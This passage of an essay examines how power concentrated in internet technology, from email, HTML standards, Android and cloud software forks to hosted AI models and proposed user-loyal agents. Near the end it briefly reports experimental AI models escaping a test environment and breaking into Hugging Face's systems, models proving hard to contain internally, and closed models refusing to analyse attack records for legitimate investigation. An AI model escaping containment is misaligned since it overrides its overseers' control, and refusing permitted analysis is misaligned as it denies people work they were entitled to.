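| Email hosting | Popular domains, July 2026 | Google 21.8%, Microsoft 16.8% | 800 | Berezin |

Email's concentration score is surprisingly low. It would be even lower if it counted every small business with a domain, since *State of Email DNS 2026* (DNS Archive, 2026) finds that about three-quarters of email hosting across 30 million domain records is outside Google and Microsoft. Counting mailboxes instead would raise the score, because large organizations tend to use one of those two companies. But the independent operators have less freedom than any of these counts suggests.

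### Why open standards were not enough

In *RFC 9518* (2023), Mark Nottingham, who has worked on internet standards since the late 1990s, argues that open standards may be necessary to prevent centralization but are not sufficient. Nottingham calls a function of the internet centralized when only a single organization or small group can observe, control or charge for it. A standard can allow many providers to offer that function, but it cannot make them viable or make users choose them.

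Email shows how services can become concentrated even when the protocol is open. Spam forced mail operators to adopt increasingly complicated defenses, which made servers expensive to run and gave organizations a reason to hand the job to specialists. Each operator also decides for itself what counts as spam. The protocol gives all operators the same standing, but this discretion gives large providers power over small ones. If a large provider starts rejecting a small one's messages, the small provider's customers can no longer reach a large share of the people they write to, and the provider has little recourse. A small provider that rejects a large one's messages mostly harms itself.

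An open protocol called XMPP lets people on different chat services write to each other, much as email does, but only if both services allow it. Many of the largest services did not, so their users could write only to people on the same service. Social networks were even harder to leave, because a person's friends would still be there. Nottingham says that large websites came to dominate through network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join, and through legal bans on connecting to them without permission.

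Removing centralization from one place can also move it to another. Cryptocurrencies spread record-keeping across many computers, yet a few people may hold much of the money or write most of the code. Some functions also need a center. Two organizations cannot both own the same web address, so someone has to keep the master list of names. In such cases, Nottingham thinks governing the center well is the better protection. ICANN, which oversees the list, tries to do this by giving users, governments and companies a part in its decisions.

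Nottingham still thinks standards bodies can do useful work, above all by making it easy to switch providers. That requires a standard complete enough that one product can replace another. But completeness can make a standard so complex and expensive to implement that few organizations will try. Nottingham gives web browsers as an example.

### How browser makers took over the HTML standard

The high cost of building a browser engine also affected who writes the rules for web pages. For years the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Berners-Lee founded, wrote them. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019) recounts that a rival group, WHATWG, formed in 2004 because the W3C was moving slowly and planned to shift the web toward XHTML, a new variant of HTML. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), the W3C joined WHATWG's effort in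 2006 and closed its own XHTML 2 project in 2009, but from 2012 the two groups edited separate versions of HTML. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version and let WHATWG maintain the only one.

By then WHATWG had a formal governance agreement, the *Steering Group Agreement* (2017), which gives the "final say" to a group whose founding members are Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. A new member must develop and widely distribute a major browser engine and have the approval of every existing member. The group still consists of the four founding members.

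Anyone can still read the standard, build on it or propose a change without paying a fee. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* explains that contributors must license any relevant patents free of charge. An editor decides whether a proposal has enough support from browser makers. Someone who disagrees can appeal, but the appeal goes to the same four companies. Website owners and readers can take part in the discussion but have no vote.

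WHATWG's defenders reasonably argue that a standard is useless if browsers ignore it. The W3C could publish whatever it liked, but the companies whose browsers people used decided what worked. So the agreement mostly recognized a power that browser makers already had through distribution. The committee even formally limits the largest of them. Ordinary decisions that go to a vote need a two-thirds majority, or three of the four companies, and Mozilla's vote counts as much as Google's despite Firefox's small share. But Google can add a feature to Chrome without winning a vote, and most of the web's users will then have it.

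### What resisted concentration better

Podcasting has kept more of its original openness. A podcast is a set of audio files and a public feed that lists them, in a format called RSS. Any listening app can read the feed, and a show can move to a new hosting company by redirecting the feed. Spotify tried to draw listeners away from this system by paying for exclusive shows, including Joe Rogan's in 2020, but his show returned to other platforms in 2024. But listeners who find new shows through Spotify or YouTube depend on those companies' recommendations, and a video podcast on YouTube doesn't need a public feed.

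Wikipedia stayed open in another way. It has a monopoly's market share, since almost everyone who consults a general encyclopedia online uses it, and readers have few good alternatives. But a nonprofit foundation runs it on donations, and its license lets anyone copy the articles and start a fork, which gives editors a credible way to leave and take the work with them. A group of Spanish-language editors left to start a fork in 2002, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. It never has, although the fork may not be the reason.

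The basic internet protocols still have no owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of them, lets anyone join and treats participants as individuals, not company delegates, although Nottingham concedes that the cost of taking part favors large firms. Its work has also reduced the power of network operators, which could once read and alter the web pages that passed through their equipment. Encrypted connections now prevent most of this unless the reader or the website cooperates. Operators can still block a connection, but singling out particular content is harder.

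In all three cases, people can leave without losing what they have built. The podcaster keeps the feed, the editors keep the articles, and a network that changes its supplier can still use the same protocols. An organization with its own domain can also keep its email addresses when it changes providers, so portability alone can't explain why email became more concentrated. The difference may be that a mail server has to filter messages from strangers, while a podcast app fetches only what a listener has asked for. Filtering well takes staff and a lot of data, and a large provider has more of both. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and even podcasting has become more centralized where listeners need help choosing among shows they don't know.

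### What openness achieved

With the web, ordinary people could for the first time address the whole world without a printing press or a broadcasting license, although Hindman adds that most blogs go unread. This greatly increased what Lazar calls people's "power to", even where it left them with little influence over the companies that brought them readers.

Openness also let newcomers displace dominant companies. According to Tooltester, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN led search in the early 2000s, ahead of AltaVista and others. Google passed them all, and it needed no one's permission to read the web or publish a better index of it. Google's Chrome also replaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer as the leading browser, which gave Google a similar hold on how people saw the web. WPShout reports that 65 percent of users preferred Internet Explorer in January 2009 and that the same share chose Chrome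 in January 2023.

The threat of replacement can restrain a leading company even if another giant would take its place, but only if the threat is believable. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big platforms used openness to grow, then denied it to others by closing their systems and making them hard to leave. The protocols remained available. A company that builds on HTTP need not fear that an owner will withdraw it. By contrast, Brookings notes that hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered the interface to its GPT-3.5 model.

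Google's share of the search market has barely changed in sixteen years, which suggests that open protocols alone no longer let a competitor overtake the leader. Chatbots may now be the most serious challenge to Google since it overtook Yahoo. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Colorlib, and people can reach it through any browser. But OpenAI needed enormous amounts of compute as well as the freedom to publish a website, and it rented much of that compute from Microsoft, which owns the second-largest search engine.

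## Open-source software, Android and the cloud

An open protocol lets anyone build a compatible product, while open-source software lets anyone copy, change and sell the product itself. Unhappy users can start a fork, which in principle makes any owner replaceable, but a program also needs things that can't be copied from its code, such as apps, data centers to run it in and engineers to maintain it.

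### How Google controls phones that run free software

Android, the operating system on about three-quarters of the world's smartphones, is free to copy. Google bought its original developer in 2005, expecting that people would soon do much of their searching on phones. It publishes the source code of each new version, and a manufacturer can build a phone on that code without asking Google. But the code covers only the basic system, not Google's own apps and services, which include Maps, YouTube and the Play Store, where most people get their apps.

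The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) explains how Google used those missing pieces to set terms for manufacturers. The Play Store accounted for more than 90 percent of app downloads on Android, and buyers could not lawfully download it themselves, so manufacturers considered it a "must-have". To get it, they had to sign a distribution agreement requiring them to install Google Search and, from 2012, the Chrome browser. They also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, even one with no Google apps.

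Google also paid some manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no competing search app on an agreed range of devices.

A fork also faced a technical problem. Many apps rely on Google's proprietary programming interfaces, which let them use Google's software for functions such as maps or notifications. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), the gap between these interfaces and the open code widened throughout the years the case covered. Even a complete copy of the open code would therefore have fallen further behind each year. Apps that depended on the interfaces would malfunction on a fork, and fixing them was expensive.

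In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android to protect its dominance in search. Part of its evidence was that in 2016 Google handled over 95 percent of searches on Android devices, which came with Google Search, but under 25 percent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

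Google argued that without common rules Android would splinter into incompatible versions, and that it needed the agreements to earn back its investment. The Commission replied that Google could test the phones that carried its apps without banning forks on other phones, and that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year.

The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022, but annulled the finding about the revenue-sharing payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. Horne (2026) reports in *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* that Google still says Android offers choice. *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, explains that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the anti-fragmentation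 agreements. So the case establishes that Google deliberately kept forks off the market, but not how well they would have sold.

In October 2018 Google began letting manufacturers sell phones running Android forks in Europe alongside phones with its apps, and started charging for the apps. No fork has since won a large share of the European market. This suggests that the Play Store protected Google even without the ban on forks, though it is only a partial test because Google had already enforced the ban for years.

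### What Amazon and Huawei could do without Google

Amazon built a fork of Android called Fire OS and used it in its Fire Phone, which went on sale in 2014. Amazon's app store had about 240,000 apps, while the Play Store had over a million, and owners of the phone had no easy access to Gmail, YouTube or Google Maps, according to Fortune (2014). Amazon soon cut the price to 99 cents, but sales barely improved. The company took a $170 million charge, mostly because of the phone, and stopped making it in 2015.

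Google's contracts only partly explain why Amazon's Fire Phone failed. Fortune (2015) reports that Amazon blamed its own pricing, while others in the industry blamed a design whose main attraction was easier shopping at Amazon. The better evidence against Google is that six of the largest manufacturers refused to develop devices with Fire OS, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Amazon's cheap Fire tablets did survive on the same fork of Android, partly because Amazon could also earn money from the books and videos people bought on them.

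Huawei lost Google's apps for a different reason. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, so Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. Android's open-source code remained available to anyone, and Huawei kept using it. This worked well in China, where buyers already got their apps from sources other than the Play Store. Outside China, Huawei's phone sales collapsed. The missing apps were one cause, but from 2020 the United States also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, and sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

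Huawei then used the time to replace Android altogether. Early versions of its HarmonyOS could still run Android apps, but version 5, released in 2024, could not. According to company figures, by November 2026 more than 100 million devices ran version 5 or later, and over 460,000 apps and services were available (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices*, in the state-run Global Times). Huawei also regained first place in China's phone market in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *China smartphone shipments fall 3% in first half*).

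HarmonyOS had 22 percent of phone sales in mainland China in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of the iPhone's 18 percent, according to *Counterpoint Research报告显示* (2026), a note by the Chinese financial site 金融界 on figures from the analysts Counterpoint. Its worldwide share was only 5 percent, most of it in China, while Android had 74 percent, according to TransMedia's *Android lidera mercado de sistemas operativos móviles a nivel global* (2026).

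Open code protected Huawei against losing a supplier, because neither Google nor the US government could take back what Google had already published. But few companies could have afforded to build what was missing, and Huawei had a huge home market where Google's services were already absent. Huawei has also copied part of Google's arrangement by giving the basic system to a Chinese foundation as an open-source project called OpenHarmony, while keeping its own apps and services proprietary.

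### When cloud companies sell other people's software

Besides renting out computers, cloud companies run software for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Open-source licenses let these companies install someone else's program in their data centers and charge for access without paying its developers. The small companies that wrote much of this software struggled to compete, because they lacked data centers and customers already kept their data with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

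Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text such as a shop's catalog, appeared in 2010. Elastic, a company built around it, sold support and extra features. In 2015 Amazon began selling a hosted version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service. Elastic accused Amazon of misusing its trademark and, in 2021, changed the license for new versions. Anyone selling those versions as a service had to get Elastic's permission or publish all the code they used to run the service.

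Amazon instead took the last version that the old license still covered and started a fork called OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added an open license again, the AGPL, which requires anyone offering a modified version online to share the changes with its users. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the restrictive license had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers rarely confused the two products. A month later Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects.

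The dispute over Redis moved much faster. Websites use Redis to keep data in a computer's memory, where they can fetch it quickly. Its owner restricted the license in March 2024, and about a week later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon then priced its hosted Valkey 20 to 33 percent below its hosted Redis. Microsoft instead made a deal to keep offering Redis. In May 2025 Redis, too, added the AGPL.

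Terraform's fork came from smaller companies. Engineers describe the servers they want in a text file, and Terraform sets them up on the cloud they choose. In August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, barred others from using new versions in competing products. Several startups that sold tools for managing Terraform responded by creating a fork, OpenTofu, which also joined the Linux Foundation. They were lucky that the plugins connecting Terraform to each cloud kept their open licenses. HashiCorp did restrict its online directory of plugins, so the startups built another. IBM has since bought HashiCorp, and Terraform has not returned to an open license.

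The blogger randogoth points out in *Free, Not Open* (2026) that reselling the software was "kind of the whole point of the license". Customers did benefit. Without the forks, Elastic and Redis could have decided who could host new versions of their software and on what terms. A customer who dislikes Amazon's Valkey service can now run its own copy of Valkey or move to another cloud that offers it. Amazon also sells proprietary databases, which are much harder to leave because no other cloud offers them.

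But the forks also show how unequal the two sides were. Amazon could pay engineers to continue Elasticsearch without Elastic, but Elastic could not replace Amazon's data centers. With Valkey, several large companies now share control of code that one small company used to direct, and they still get most of the money from hosting. Only OpenTofu clearly protected smaller companies from a larger one. In all three cases, control of the program became less concentrated, but the companies that owned the computers kept their position, as Teece's theory would predict.

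That position is strong but not fixed. The analysts at Synergy Research Group estimate each company's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |

The 2025 figures come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The three companies' combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent over two years and has since fallen back to 61. SpaceX, with 3 percent, and the AI developer Anthropic, with 2 percent, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Adding up the squares of all the shares Haranas lists gives a concentration index of about 1,350, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market, although moving a company's data and software to another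 provider can be expensive.

### Why no company controls Linux

No company could change Linux's license the way Elastic changed Elasticsearch's. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. Android is built on it, and according to Lawfare, it now runs most of the world's computers, including most phones and web servers.

Linux's license, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer the modified source code on the same terms. Samsung or Google can adapt Linux for a phone, but neither can ship an improved version and keep the improvements to itself. This also discourages permanent forks. A company that keeps its changes separate must fit them into each new release, so it usually saves money by persuading the maintainers to accept them into the main version.

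Divided copyright makes the license very hard to change. Thousands of contributors or their employers own the parts they wrote, and all of them would have to agree to a new license unless someone rewrote the code of those who refused. Elastic and HashiCorp had asked outside contributors to sign agreements that gave the companies broad rights over their work. Redis didn't need such agreements, because its old license let anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms.

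The funding is divided too. Intel, Red Hat, Google, AMD and many others pay their own engineers to work on Linux because their products depend on it, and they also fund the Linux Foundation, which pays Torvalds. If one company left, the others would still have reason to continue. Torvalds makes the final decision on what goes into the main version, but he would lose much of that power if the large contributors moved to a fork.

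Governments can still influence the project under this arrangement. In October 2024 the project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. They could still copy the code but no longer had an official role in deciding what went into it.

Linux weakened incumbents. It took business from Sun Microsystems, whose expensive machines ran a proprietary operating system, and Oracle agreed in 2009 to buy Sun. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah, a former employee of the Linux vendor Red Hat, argues that the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which no longer had to rent an operating system. Those companies were startups when they chose Linux, and some are incumbents today.

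The Apache web server suggests that a strict license isn't essential. Its license lets companies keep their changes secret, but a nonprofit foundation runs the project, so no single company can redirect it. O'Reilly recounts that Netscape and Microsoft both tried to dominate web servers with products full of built-in features. Apache stayed simple, let anyone add an extension without permission, and became by far the most popular web server.

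Most software has too few wealthy users to support it in this way. Small projects often depend on the attention they attract, and AI is reducing it. Randogoth's example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator says that it is more widely used than ever, but that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 percent and revenue by nearly 80 percent. Many people now use the toolkit through AI coding agents, so fewer of them see the paid products it advertises.

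### PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA

The software for building AI models combines both patterns. Researchers write models in a framework, a toolkit that handles the mathematics of training. Google released one called TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch about a year later. Both were open source. Researchers found PyTorch easier to write and debug, and within a few years most of them had switched. Google's size and head start did not keep them on TensorFlow, because they could read the code of both frameworks, try both at no cost and rewrite their models in days or weeks.

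In 2022 Meta gave PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, whose founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. Meta's engineers still do much of the work and have a large influence on the design. But if Meta steered the project in a direction the other members disliked, they would have the right and the money to fork it.

PyTorch relies on other software to turn an operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips, this is done by CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, and by libraries that its engineers have tuned ever since. CUDA is free to download, but most of it is closed-source, it works only with Nvidia's chips, and its license restricts attempts to translate its output for other companies' chips. Free software complements Nvidia's hardware whether it is open,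 like PyTorch, or mostly closed, like CUDA.

A competing chipmaker therefore has to match years of software development as well as the chip. PyTorch makes this easier because its code is open, so AMD could add support for its own chips. A model written entirely in PyTorch can often move to them with few changes, but code written directly for CUDA to gain speed takes much more work to move. The largest buyers can afford that work. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. A university laboratory with two engineers is more likely to buy whatever chips already run its code.

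PyTorch differs from Android in that no company keeps to itself the parts competitors need to connect to it. This has made Nvidia easier to replace than if CUDA were the only way to program a model, but it has not ended Nvidia's lead.

### Did open source free developers but not users?

The historian of computing Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that open source failed in its original political aim of freeing computer users and freed developers instead. The free software movement began with the worry that whoever controls a program can control the people who use it, as Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* puts it. The term "open source" caught on in 1998 among people who wanted to leave the movement's politics behind. Kelkar does not call this a betrayal. In the early decades of computing, a user was often a laboratory that wrote its own programs, so freedom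 for users and freedom for programmers were much the same thing. That changed once most users could not program.

Phones support Kelkar's argument. The GPL entitles a phone's owner to the source code of the phone's copy of Linux, but the manufacturer can still lock the phone so that it won't run a modified version. A later version of the GPL prohibits this for many consumer products, but Torvalds declined to adopt it for Linux. The GPL gives users of online services even less, because a company that runs modified Linux on its own servers isn't distributing it and so doesn't have to give them any code.

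The clearest winners were organizations with enough engineers to run and change software themselves. Many of these were users of software, including the startups that chose Linux over Sun, and they became able to refuse a supplier. Not all developers gained this independence. A programmer who writes an Android app may still need Google's store to reach customers, and Elastic's programmers could not stop Amazon from selling their work.

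Some people who don't program gained it too. Anyone can install the free office suite LibreOffice, which volunteers forked from OpenOffice in 2010 because they distrusted its new owner, Oracle. They could copy the whole product because an office suite runs on the user's computer and needs no data center. Users could escape Oracle's control without reading any code, but only because some programmers were willing to leave.

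## Wider use of AI

LibreOffice's users could leave Oracle because the program was already on their own computers. Most people who use AI don't have the model on theirs. They use a hosted model, which runs in a data center and answers requests sent over the internet. The provider keeps the model and controls most of the terms.

Price is the simplest of these terms. When Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost for two weeks, after which they would have to buy credits, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

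Providers also decide which requests their models will answer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Such rules may protect the public but still block a user's legitimate request. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyze the records because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights.

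A provider can also usually read what its users type. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for people getting around the filters. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, though customers can use it to compete with almost any other company.

### When providers withdraw access

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a startup that sold a code editor with AI built in, with less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf had been willing to keep paying. It found some capacity at other companies that host Claude, but not enough, so people on free accounts lost the models unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts.

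Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of compute. OpenAI's deal fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by mid-July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again.

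In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms from places where it does not sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a company in Singapore could lose access to Claude because of its owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the security reason that governments in those places can force companies to share data or help their intelligence services. It adds that these customers might use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American developers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

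Cursor, another AI code editor, had more warning. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would withhold its next model, Astra, because it did not trust Elon Musk's companies to obey its terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that the notice period was the longest the contract allowed. European rules on switching cloud providers did not help Cursor, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

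*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline and, on December 2, announced a new agreement that included Astra. Cursor never lost access, but it had a rich owner, a competing model it had helped to build, and users who could connect their own OpenAI accounts. A small company with the same contract would have had little to rely on besides the notice period.

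A government can also order a provider to withdraw a hosted model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable's launch, Anthropic received a US directive to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that greeted Fable about once a minute, and it logged a reply at 9:57 that evening and an error at 9:59.

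The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the reported method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable came back for everyone on July 1. Users in Kenya or Canada could not vote for or against the government that had cut off their access to Fable.

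Customers do have some influence when they can switch to a competitor. After Fable's return, Anthropic still planned to charge subscribers extra for the model, but in July it added Fable permanently to its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. This explanation is plausible, but it is one observer's inference, and subscribers on cheaper plans still had to buy credits.

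### How many providers customers can choose from

Many people and businesses use hosted models, but far fewer companies supply them. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than a million business customers.

The estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle 88 percent of businesses' use comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on AI in business (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies that already use it to estimate how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published financial figures where it could. The result is an estimate of spending based on what people remembered or guessed, and it's now a year old.

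Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares give a concentration index of at least 2,770. The venture firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found in its own survey that OpenAI received about 56 percent of spending, which would by itself contribute 3,136 to the index. The surveys may not have counted the same kinds of spending, and they differ on which company leads, but both sets of figures indicate a highly concentrated market.

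Even so, market leadership has changed quickly. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share was 50 percent in 2023, when Anthropic's was only 12 percent. Yet The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that only 11 percent of teams had changed providers in the year to mid-2025. In a fast-growing market, new spending can go to a new leader while existing customers stay with their providers. A business choosing its first model has several good options, but switching may be much harder once it has built its products around one.

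### Universal telephone service under a monopoly

The American telephone network came to reach nearly everyone while one company controlled most of it. Early on, though, that company had many competitors. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, many of them serving small towns and farms that the Bell company had neglected. The country had fewer than 300,000 telephones in 1893 and about six million in 1907, nearly half of them on independent networks. Bell would not connect its customers to its competitors' customers, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town might need two telephones.

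Theodore Vail took over Bell's parent company, AT&T, in 1907 and gave it the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". The historian Milton Mueller argues in *Universal Service* (1997) that Vail meant a single network, run by AT&T, on which any subscriber could call any other, rather than a telephone in every home. AT&T bought many of the independent telephone companies and took control of Western Union, the telegraph company.

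Under threat from antitrust officials, AT&T promised in the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913 to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. But it didn't have to connect local calls between competing networks, so the independents' customers still couldn't call AT&T customers in the same town. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge again with regulators' approval, which they nearly always gave. By the mid-1930s AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

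Telephone access kept growing, except for a setback during the Depression. About 35 percent of households had a telephone in 1920, 62 percent in 1950 and over 90 percent in 1970. Regulation protected these households. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an interstate carrier had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, at just and reasonable rates, and could not discriminate unfairly between customers. State commissions regulated local rates. Carriers later also needed permission to stop serving a community.

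Regulation did not give most households a choice of phone company or much say over their equipment. AT&T banned devices it had not supplied and fought for years against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, until a court ruled against the company in 1956. Most Americans still had no choice of local phone company after the government broke up AT&T in 1984.

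So near-universal use is compatible with monopoly, although the growth in telephone use before 1907 suggests that it did not require one. Telephone users could constrain AT&T through regulators but could rarely switch to another company. Users of hosted AI can choose among several strong providers, but in most places no law obliges a provider to serve them, to keep a model available or to charge a fair price. If they had fewer providers to choose from, they would have much less protection than telephone subscribers had in 1950.

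### Models that stay inside the labs

AI subscribers may not be using their providers' best models, whereas telephone subscribers at least used the same network as AT&T's executives. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

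A lab that sells everyone its second-best model but keeps the best for itself can remain much more powerful than its customers. If it uses the best model for its own research, it may improve faster than a customer doing similar work with the weaker one, and the customer could not close that gap by buying a subscription. The gap could matter even more if the lab started competing with the customer.

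Withholding a model can still be right. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and if nobody can control it reliably, wider access would spread the danger. But keeping it within the company that developed it is not a complete solution, and Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not make a model safe.

Companies have tried a middle course, in which selected organizations get a model first. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to partners, including Apple, for defensive security work months before the public got Fable. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Whoever picks the organizations gains a new kind of power, because an approved bank, for example, can find and fix the flaws in its software months before its competitors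 can. The number of people who use AI is therefore a poor measure of equal access unless one also knows how long they waited and who had the model in the meantime.

### Who gains power by using AI

Access to AI that the provider can withdraw may still help people challenge someone else. Startups are one example. Menlo estimates that they earned 63 percent of the revenue from AI applications for businesses in 2025, up from 36 percent the year before. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had an early lead and a huge sales network, but Cursor took much of its market. One reason was that Cursor let programmers use whichever company's model was best, while Microsoft depended on its choice of partners. Renting models helped Cursor compete with Microsoft, but it also left Cursor vulnerable to the companies that supplied them.

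Activists also report gains. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes the Human Rights Foundation's work with dozens of human rights advocates from countries including Afghanistan and Venezuela. Activists who could rarely have afforded programmers have made apps that help the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organizing protests more securely, by telling an AI assistant what they wanted. These examples come from an advocate, and they don't show whether any government had to change course.

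Gladstein also thinks hosted models are dangerous for activists. The provider can read their plans, governments can ask the provider for records, and a subscription usually requires a bank card. Running a model privately avoids all this, but models small enough for a phone are still too weak to power the assistants activists need.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps people in disputes with companies. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran AI-detection software on complaints that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win relief from the financial company. People who use AI may be better at complaining anyway, but in their experiments, editing by ChatGPT also made complaints more persuasive. Winning a refund this way is more than a convenience, because it constrains a bank a little.

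The bank can use AI too. If it automates its replies, or a landlord uses AI to file more evictions, the weaker side may end up no better off. AI probably helps the weaker side most when that side had no help before and its opponent already had all the lawyers it could use, because a first source of decent legal advice can change the outcome of a case and a tenth lawyer rarely does. But AI can also invent legal cases, and judges have punished people who cited them. A tenant with no lawyer to check the draft is more likely to cite one.

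### Agents that answer to their users

AI agents could change this balance further, because they carry out tasks with little supervision. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that most agents will work like platforms. A platform is a company that stands between users and the things they want, as Amazon does between shoppers and sellers. It serves both sides, takes a cut and makes the rules. An agent that books hotels might favor those that pay the company that owns it, and the user might never notice because they no longer compare hotels themselves. The agent would also be hard to replace after years of learning the user's habits.

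The proposed alternative is an "agent advocate", which represents only its user, as a lawyer should represent a client. It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed, or run a group chat for friends who use different messaging services. People could then leave a platform without losing their contacts.

Kapoor and colleagues think this would require capable models that no platform owns, affordable compute, and rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents. Advocates could run on closed models, but Kapoor and colleagues consider that too fragile because the provider might change its strategy. What happened to Windsurf and Cursor supports this concern.

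They take several objections seriously. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that starts out selling advocates may later find platform agents more profitable, and most people may prefer whatever the large platforms offer. What they feared has mostly happened since then. MacRumors reports that by October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all introduced their own agents.

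Users would also need protection from fraud when their agents deal with strangers' agents. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that identify trustworthy agents, and clearinghouses that monitor transactions and handle misconduct. They doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would do only one job. That may be too optimistic, because filtering spam was also only one job, and it helped move email to a few large providers.

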